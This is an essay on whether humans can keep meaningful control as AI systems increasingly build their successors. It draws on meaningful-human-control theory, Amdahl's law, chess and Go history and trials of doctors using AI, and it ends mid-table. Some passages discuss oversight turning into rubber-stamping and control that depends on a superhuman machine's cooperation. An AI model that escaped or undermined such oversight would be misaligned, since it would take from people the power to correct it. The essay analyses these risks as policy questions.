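# Human-AI partnership or human obsolescence: can people stay meaningfully involved as AI accelerates?

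## What it means for people to stay involved

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build new ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), people drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now delegates a growing share of those steps to AI. If this trend continues far enough, an AI system will design and develop its own successor with no human work, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

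By late 2026, the question of what part people should keep had become a question about legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for a law on the most advanced models, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that he distinguishes AI that helps people develop AI from AI that builds its successor without human participation. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), draws a similar line between weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is used to make more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron, and strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which he thinks has never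 happened. He opposes a ban on weak recursion, but he too wants people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

At least these two agree that AI should not run the whole process. A physics professor in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". It remains unclear what control "in actual fact" consists of, and whether people can keep it once they do little of the work. *Iron Makes Iron* addresses this problem when it discusses a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The study found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. The essay argues that if human researchers choose the tasks and human managers choose the goals, people still direct the work, however small their share of it. That is a fair point,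 but it assumes that choosing the tasks gives people real power over the result.

### Contribution, authority, understanding and stake

Engineers say a person is *in the loop* if they must act or approve before an automatic system proceeds, and *on the loop* if the system proceeds by itself while they watch and can intervene. For example, a nurse who must press a button before a pump delivers each dose is in the loop, while a nurse who watches the pump's readings and can switch it off is on the loop.

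We can't tell from either phrase whether the nurse improves the treatment, or whether anyone would listen if she objected. An ordinary business illustrates the further distinctions we need.

Suppose a woman inherits a hotel. She has never worked in one, and the hotel would run just as well if she never visited. Her *contribution*, meaning what a person adds to the quality of the result, is zero. But she has *authority*, the enforceable power to decide, refuse or reverse, whether or not the holder improves anything. She can dismiss the manager or close the hotel, and a court will back her if he refuses to leave. She also receives the profits and decides whether to expand or sell, so she has a *stake*, a secure share in the benefits of a process and some power over where it goes. The manager has the *understanding*, because he knows why winter bookings fell and which supplier overcharges. He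 contributes a great deal but has only the authority she delegates to him. The night porter also contributes, but he has almost no stake, since the manager can replace him next week.

The porter shows that being useful does not guarantee a stake, and the owner shows that a person can have one without being useful. But the owner's position is weaker than her formal rights suggest. If profits drop, she has to rely on the manager to tell her why, and if no other manager is available, her power to dismiss him is of little use. Her authority depends on a court outside the hotel, some understanding of what goes on inside it, and another manager she could hire.

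People often confuse contribution with authority when they talk about "keeping humans involved". A person who improves an AI system's answers is contributing, but the next model may make that contribution unnecessary. A person with the legal power to stop a training run has authority. A better model does not automatically remove that authority, but it may leave the person unable to tell when to use it.

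### When control is meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle but had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

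The two philosophers argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person may be able to influence one part of a system but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may lack the information and options to do anything useful, as when the whole job is to push a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose action makes a difference may misjudge what the machine can do. The philosophers instead propose two conditions, both necessary.

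The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and devices lie between the person and the effect. The idea borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the facts or the reasons were different, the system would change its behaviour to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures without error, but it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking, since a system can give the right answers for a reason that fails when conditions change.

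The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one meets both requirements. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

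On this account, a person can control a system without approving every action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who understands an autonomous weapon and restricts it to suitable operations could control it from a distance, without the human decision shortly before each attack that some critics demand. They doubt, though, that existing military procedures give commanders enough understanding to do so. In AI development, the account can favour an engineer who sets good limits in advance over one who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* (2026) that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check in time what AI agents have done. Such an engineer is in the loop, but unless someone else in the chain understands the code, nobody meets the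 tracing condition.

The account also doesn't ensure that most people have a say, because it requires the system to track human reasons without specifying whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. By the same reasoning, if an AI company's systems did exactly what a few executives wanted, and those executives understood the systems and answered for them, the company could satisfy both conditions even if no one else had any say.

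### The argument for staying in the loop, and the argument that it cannot last

The case for keeping people inside AI development runs roughly as follows.

1. The choices that will shape the future most are choices about how to develop AI.
2. People who take no part in AI development cannot steer it.
3. Institutions serve the people they need or the people they must obey.
4. So people who take no part in AI development will lose their stake in what follows.

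The opening premise makes a large claim by ranking choices about AI above all others in history. One can accept that these choices matter a great deal without accepting that ranking. Amodei's essay supports this weaker claim, since he holds that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what its builders decide and on how societies govern it. His point about societies also weakens the claim that outsiders cannot steer AI, because a legislature can forbid a training run without writing any of the code.

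The claim that people who take no part cannot steer depends on what "take part" means. If it means contributing to the work, the hotel owner is a counterexample. If it means holding authority, the claim is close to true by definition, but the argument then gives a reason to keep people in charge and no reason to keep them *useful*. The premise about institutions has the same ambiguity, since it is worded "need *or* must obey". People whom no institution needs could still keep their stake through votes, courts and property, provided that those remain enforceable when their holders have nothing else to bargain with. Whether they would is an empirical question, and the obvious place to look for evidence is states that live on oil and hardly need their citizens' labour or taxes.

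The opposing case does not deny that people would lose something. It holds that they cannot prevent the loss by insisting on human steps.

1. Human steps are slow compared with the machine steps around them.
2. A company or state that drops human steps gains on rivals that keep them.
3. As AI systems improve, the gap in ability widens, so people add less to the result and understand less of what they approve.
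4. So human steps will disappear, or survive only as a formality.

Parts of this are much older than today's AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, argued that people may come to understand a machine's operation only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is too late to matter. A switch is not enough by itself, because an operator can have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. In Wiener's own example, which is close to the hotel example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should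 have stopped production six months earlier.

We want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help us, and also obedient, but Wiener also thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their duller Roman masters. Such a master had all the legal authority but lacked the understanding to direct someone who saw further than he did.

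The premise about rivals seems to me the most open to challenge, or at least the one that people can do most about. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Diario TI reports that he wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public. A company gains by dropping a human step only if it is allowed to, so a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage. But such a rule would not bind a foreign state that refuses to sign. It also would not narrow the widening gap in ability, so a person whose signature the law requires may still not understand the document.

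### What a human step costs

How much a rival gains by removing people is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a project made up of steps that must follow one another, and let the whole project take one unit of time before any automation. People do a fraction *h* of the work, measured by time, and machines do the remaining 1 − *h*. Now make the machine steps *s* times faster and leave the human steps as they were. The project takes

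*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*

units of time, so the total speed-up is

*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, (1 − *h*)/*s* approaches zero and *S* approaches 1/*h*, which it can never exceed. If people keep 10% of the sequence, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if machines finish their part instantly. Computer engineers call this result Amdahl's law.

| Share of the sequence that people keep | Machine steps 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Limit (1/*h*) |
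|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 10% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Keeping human steps holds a company back only slightly at first, but more as machines get faster. With machine steps twice as fast, a company that keeps a 10% human share moves at 1.8 times its old speed, while a rival with no human steps moves at 2 times. A careful company might happily accept that 9% difference in exchange for fewer mistakes. With machine steps a hundred times faster, keeping the same 10% means losing more than nine-tenths of the speed it could have had. A company's willingness to keep people in the loop today is therefore poor evidence about what it will do later.

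The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and converting other people's data into comparable form. In one case, a judgement that took a few seconds required several hours of calculation beforehand. If a machine had done all of this preparation instantly, he could have worked at most about 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15% would still have taken him just as long. He studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

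The 1/*h* limit assumes that each step waits for the one before, but laboratories often do many things at once. While one result waits for a reviewer, machines can carry on with other work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule that makes companies wait 60 days before using a new model for research. They found that the rule would delay superintelligence by only about four months in total, because research would continue with the previous model, which is slightly behind.

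The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Licklider noticed that he had chosen problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a faster assistant would have changed what he worked on as well as how quickly he finished. Such changes can raise or lower the human share. A team might replace ten approvals with one that covers a thousand experiments, which lowers *h* and means each experiment gets less scrutiny. Or the machines might produce so much that reviewing it takes up more of the team's time than before. And the formula counts every hour equally, even though an hour in which someone notices that the project has the wrong goal may save more time than it takes.

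Moving people from in the loop to on the loop means the work no longer waits for them, so *h* falls to zero and the limit appears not to apply. It also brings back Wiener's problem in another form. A watcher can prevent harm only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act in less time than the system needs to do something irreversible. Wiener's example was a driver who reacts after the car has already hit the wall. Cao proposes judging human oversight by a similar quantity, the time engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. Faster machines leave the watcher less time, and the formula for *S* does not account for this.

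### Licklider's interim and Good's condition

Both sides of the present argument date back to the early 1960s. Licklider's paper, published in March 1960 in the *IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics*, is the classic statement of partnership. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, because the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. Computers would do the routine work between decisions.

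In the paper, Licklider was optimistic about the partnership between people and computers but cautious about how long it would last. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex technological systems, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He took that to leave about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He even qualified the human role that looks most secure, setting goals, with the words "at least in the early years".

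Licklider also described people who remained in a system without being partners in it. In some large automated systems of the 1950s, the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He did not count this as symbiosis, in which each side needs what the other contributes, as the wasp and the fig do. He said little about what role people would have once machines no longer needed their contribution.

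I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing, considered what would follow Licklider's interim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition implies that the machine would be better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't establish how fast or how far the explosion would go, so Good was more certain than the argument justifies. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build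 the machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) reproduces.

Good's best-known line calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out the proviso, as Gizmodo did when it quoted the passage. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In Good's account, people no longer need to invent anything once the machine exists, and they stay in control only if it cooperates.

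This is an odd sort of control, because people depend on the machine for the understanding they need to exercise it. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use, so he did not expect people to work out the method of control for themselves. Whether this could satisfy the tracing condition depends on whether people can check the machine's explanation. A hotel owner has the same difficulty if she learns how to supervise her manager only from the manager. The advice may be honest and even excellent, but she needs another source to know that.

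## Chess and Go: when the human partner stopped adding strength

A chess player who follows bad advice loses, and everyone can see it. The hotel owner has no such check. Chess therefore gives unusually clear evidence about how long a person can still improve on the moves of a machine that already plays better than they do, the stage Licklider called an interim.

### From opponent to partner

In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat every one. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million possible moves a second. Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that computer superiority had always been a matter of time. By 2010 a $50 program for a home PC could easily beat most grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title.

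In 1998, after losing to a computer, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player had a PC beside him. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov's explanation is that he had been better at calculating tactics, and the machines now did that for both players. Six games is a very small sample, but if he is right, the computers raised the standard of play and also removed the stronger player's advantage.

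In 2005 the chess website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with powerful equipment. Two Hydra supercomputers, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5.

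Chess ratings predict results. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should score, on average,

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Some of the grandmasters in the event were 1,000 points stronger than the amateurs. Without computers, the amateurs could have expected about one point from 300 games against them.

Cramton and Stephen describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three candidate moves, either from experience or because their engines (the programs that calculate chess moves) agreed on them. Each man then analysed different lines. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, a comparison that an engine running alone could not make. They had studied how each engine evaluated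 particular kinds of position, so they had some idea which to trust when the two differed.

They also directed the search. Engines of that period looked a limited number of moves ahead and missed whatever lay just beyond, a weakness called the horizon effect. A person could get around it by entering a promising line and letting the engine search again from the end of it. They did much of the work before the games began. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of games between engines, and in the decisive win over Dobrov the pair used a move he had found in a correspondence game months earlier. Later in that game they rejected the top choice of almost every engine because a different move would pull Dobrov's queen out of position.

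Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine could beat a strong human with a machine by using a better process, but a four-game final is little evidence for that claim. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that the next tournament went to Zor_champ, a team running Hydra, so hardware mattered as well.

### When the human contribution ended

How long people could keep helping depended on how much time they had for each move. In games lasting an hour or two, the human advantage looked fragile by 2007. In June of that year, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing by itself, finished first in a field of 112, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the Rybka engine, won the final playing with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings,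 according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, computer chess expert Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008 with 849 by engines alone from the same years. He judged the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine released in 2013. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Some freestyle entrants, such as Mission Control, were machines playing alone, so the comparison probably understates what the human-led teams could do.

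In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four things a human partner could add: steering the search, noticing where engines disagree, managing the clock and setting traps in the opening. He reported that some computer chess enthusiasts believed people no longer added anything at ninety minutes a game but still did at a day per move. In a short game, a person's interventions might be no better than noise.

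The tournaments that followed roughly fit this. The Freestyle Battle of 2014 let its 30 entrants use any help they liked (Nickel, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014), and a human-led team, Intagrand, won it (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). But people also lost games that their engines would not have lost. Ozymandia lists several that turned on a mistyped move, including one in which a player moved his rook to the wrong square and failed to capture the queen (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*). In 2017, an engine entry called Zor finished first in a $20,000 event, and the best human-computer team came third. Ozymandias calculated that 89% of games there were drawn, excluding forfeits, lost connections and most of the blunders (*IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*).

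Correspondence chess gave people far more time. Its world championship allows engines, and in the 32nd final players had 50 days for every ten moves. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, has compiled the results of the first 32 finals, and Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) gives those of the 33rd.

| World final | Years | Drawn games | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
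| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

The dip in draws in the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* shows that 116 of the 120 games not involving that player were draws. The only ten wins in the 33rd final occurred because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the event, and the ten players who gained those wins shared the title. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, and all of those games were draws.

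The run of draws shows that, at this level, no player can now add enough to win, but it does not prove that the human contribution is zero. Better play on both sides produces more draws, whether the improvement comes from the people or the engines, and a person might still be finding slightly better moves that don't change the result. A direct test would match an expert and his engines against a novice running the same engines.

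Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, thinks people kept an advantage until very recently. In his victory report, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he says that he came up with the new ideas and long-term plans and used computers to check them. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) includes the games, which makes his evidence easier to judge. In one earlier win, the top choice of the engines of the time was a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a dead draw. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to find.

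Then engines based on neural networks arrived, and in the final Edwards won only two games, one of them because of a clerical error. Against Sergey Osipov he worked out a four-step plan to lure a black pawn down the board. The second step took dozens of moves. The third would have needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty, so he tried something else. He may well have understood the position better than his engines did, but the game still ended in a draw.

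*AI in Chess* (2026), a web compilation of mixed reliability, dates the end of the partnership to around 2014, while Edwards's account dates it to about 2022. Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate fast games from those in which players have days to think. In fast games, human help stopped winning tournaments somewhere between 2014 and 2017, sixteen to nineteen years after León, which is close to Licklider's guess of fifteen. In the slower games, it remained useful for perhaps another five to eight years. *AI in Chess* also rates Stockfish above 3,700, some 820 points ahead of the best human players. By the rating formula, the world's best player would score less than one point in a hundred games against it. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is enormous.

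Even the skill that won the 2005 tournament now has an automated version. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes how a researcher named Zahavy and his colleagues combined up to ten differently trained versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. When one approach got stuck, the combined program switched to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to defeat chess engines.

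Correspondence chess players still decide which move to send, and no rule requires them to follow the engine's recommendation, but they rarely have a good reason to choose a different move. Players seem to mind this less than one might expect. Entries for the preliminary rounds rose by almost 23% in 2026, although the organisers could find only 15 willing qualifiers for the 17 places in the 34th final.

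### What people learned from the machines

People can still learn from a machine even when they can no longer improve its play. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, and strong Go programs became available over the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much the player's choice changed the chance of winning compared with KataGo's best move. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game.

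Go players' decision quality barely rose for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences earlier, and their new moves improved. Before AlphaGo, a move that took the game outside recorded sequences scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar move by the same player at the same stage of the game. After AlphaGo, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new moves scored 1.11 points higher, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

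Pure memorisation of the programs' moves is very unlikely to explain the players' improvement, because they also improved where memory would have been little help. Shin and colleagues set aside the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found a similar improvement in the rest. They also found it between moves 21 and 50, when at least 99% of games had left every recorded sequence. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line improved too. The study can't show exactly what caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group of professionals who had not been exposed to AI. Some of it may have come from harder work, since Lee said that AlphaGo made him realise he had to study more.

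Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human games did not contain and tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025). A neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. For each concept, they searched for the vector *v* that satisfied the constraints defining it and had the smallest sum of absolute values, written min ‖*v*‖₁. Minimising the sum pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. They kept a concept only if it carried information missing from human games and they could teach it to another AI.

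Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again on further positions, and all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one position, most strong players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

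Four players are too few to say much about the size of the effect, and agreeing with AlphaZero on selected positions doesn't show that they would win more games. The researchers also discarded whatever they could not teach to another AI, so we can't infer from the result how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could ever learn. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants people to understand the machines they answer for. People can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has learned, if someone does the work of extracting it.

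### Why people still play chess for an audience

People did not lose interest in chess after 1997, although Kasparov recalls many predictions that they would. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reported that Magnus Carlsen won a world championship match against Fabiano Caruana in 2026 after turning round a lost position in the third game. That event was also called "freestyle", but the word now refers to shuffled starting positions, and the players had no engines. In August Carlsen won the chess title at the Esports World Cup in Paris, according to News On AIR's *Magnus Carlsen wins Esports World Cup chess title for second consecutive year* (2026).

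Chess spectators want to see what a person can do, so a stronger machine is no substitute, just as a motorbike is no substitute for a sprinter. If they wanted the best moves, they would watch engines. A comeback like Carlsen's also needs an opponent who can make mistakes. Engines make so few that the organisers of their championship start games from unbalanced openings to avoid endless draws, as The Spectator Australia explains.

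Rules protect this arrangement. Tournaments ban engines, and websites run software to catch people who use them secretly. Without enforcement, any player could gain an advantage by cheating, and the others would have to cheat too or lose. The ban does little harm, since nobody outside chess needs the strongest possible move. A company that banned AI from its research would probably work more slowly, given the arithmetic of human steps, and its customers mostly wouldn't care who had done the work.

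### Where the comparison breaks down

AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner. Each game produced a score, and nobody had to decide what the score should measure. A government choosing a housing policy has no such score. Even if an AI predicts perfectly that one plan will lower rents and another will preserve a neighbourhood that its residents love, people still have to decide which they care about more. A better program could make Cramton and Stephen's choice between Fritz and Shredder for them, but it would not make this one. The housing decision depends on authority, which people could keep even after they contribute nothing to the analysis.

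Much research is only partly like chess. Raising a score on a fixed test resembles chess, so we should expect the human part to shrink in much the same way. Choosing which question deserves a year's work is less like chess, because researchers may disagree about what would count as success. Research also has no equivalent of the draw. A chess player's small improvement makes no difference if the game is drawn anyway, but a slightly better experiment may be worth having however good the others are. In this respect, chess may understate the value of human help in other fields.

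But the lack of an agreed score also makes it harder to notice when a person has stopped helping. Chess players had thousands of finished games to examine, and they still disagreed by about eight years over when the partnership ended. An official who amends an AI system's recommendations has no comparable record. He could make them slightly worse for his whole career, and neither he nor the people who appointed him could easily find out. Doctors who work with AI can check their work more easily, since a later test often shows whether the diagnosis was right.

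## Doctors working with AI: whether the pair beats the machine

A doctor and an AI system show *complementarity* if they do better together than either does alone. This requires the doctor to be right about some patients whom the AI gets wrong, and to know which patients those are. Doctors often meet the first condition, but trials suggest they have much more trouble with the second.

### A hundred patients

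Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor who sees the same patients separately gets 80 right, including 6 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the doctor overrules the AI on exactly those 6 patients, the pair gets 96 right. It can't do better by choosing between the two diagnoses, because both are wrong about the last 4. But the doctor can see only that she and the AI disagree. They disagree about at least 22 patients, and the AI is right about 16 of them. If she corrects all 6 errors but also wrongly overrules the AI on 6 other patients, the pair gets 90 right, the same as the AI alone, and a seventh wrong overruling makes it worse. If she insists on her own diagnosis every time, the pair gets 80 right.

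More generally, if she corrects a share *p* of the 6 and wrongly overrules the AI on a share *q* of the 16, the pair gets

90 + 6*p* − 16*q*

patients right. To add anything, she must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right and she is not. A doctor who can't tell these cases apart should simply accept every diagnosis the AI gives, in which case she contributes nothing.

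In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the 6% the *opportunity* and the 16% the *risk*. Always choosing the partner who is right, when only one is, would beat the better partner alone by the smaller of these two numbers. The opportunity also can't exceed the AI's error rate. Once an AI is right about 99 patients in 100, a doctor can correct at most one error, and wrongly overruling the AI once cancels that gain. Freestyle chess players faced a similar limit as their engines improved.

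### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

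On average, combining people with AI lowered performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis (*g* = −0.27), and raised it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 results involved creation, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

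Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Both effects appeared in one set of experiments, where the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

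If this holds generally, a person who improves an AI's results can start to worsen them as the AI gets better, even if the person's own skill doesn't decline. The evidence is indirect because the meta-analysis compares different tasks rather than following one task as the AI improves. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models.

### Physicians with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and others with only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians with access to it could have gained about 16 points by copying its answers.

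Later trials found that AI does help physicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), they also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate on diagnosis, to see whether physicians just needed a better way to work with the model. Physicians who used it did better than those with conventional resources, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

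Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a paper they updated in 2026, tested a much stronger model on more realistic cases. They took 100 real requests for advice that general physicians had sent to specialists, and asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans. Each physician handled six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The score combined precision *P*, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall *R*, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included:

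*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Wu and colleagues gave more weight to errors that could cause more harm. Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left out good recommendations it made. Wu and colleagues calculate that the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and the AI if physicians had included these recommendations. Like the 96 in the example, this result assumes that physicians can recognise the good recommendations.

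Only one of these studies gives enough detail to fill in a table like the one above. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered first, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

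That looks like a success for the partnership until we work out how CORA did by itself. The published counts imply the following.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

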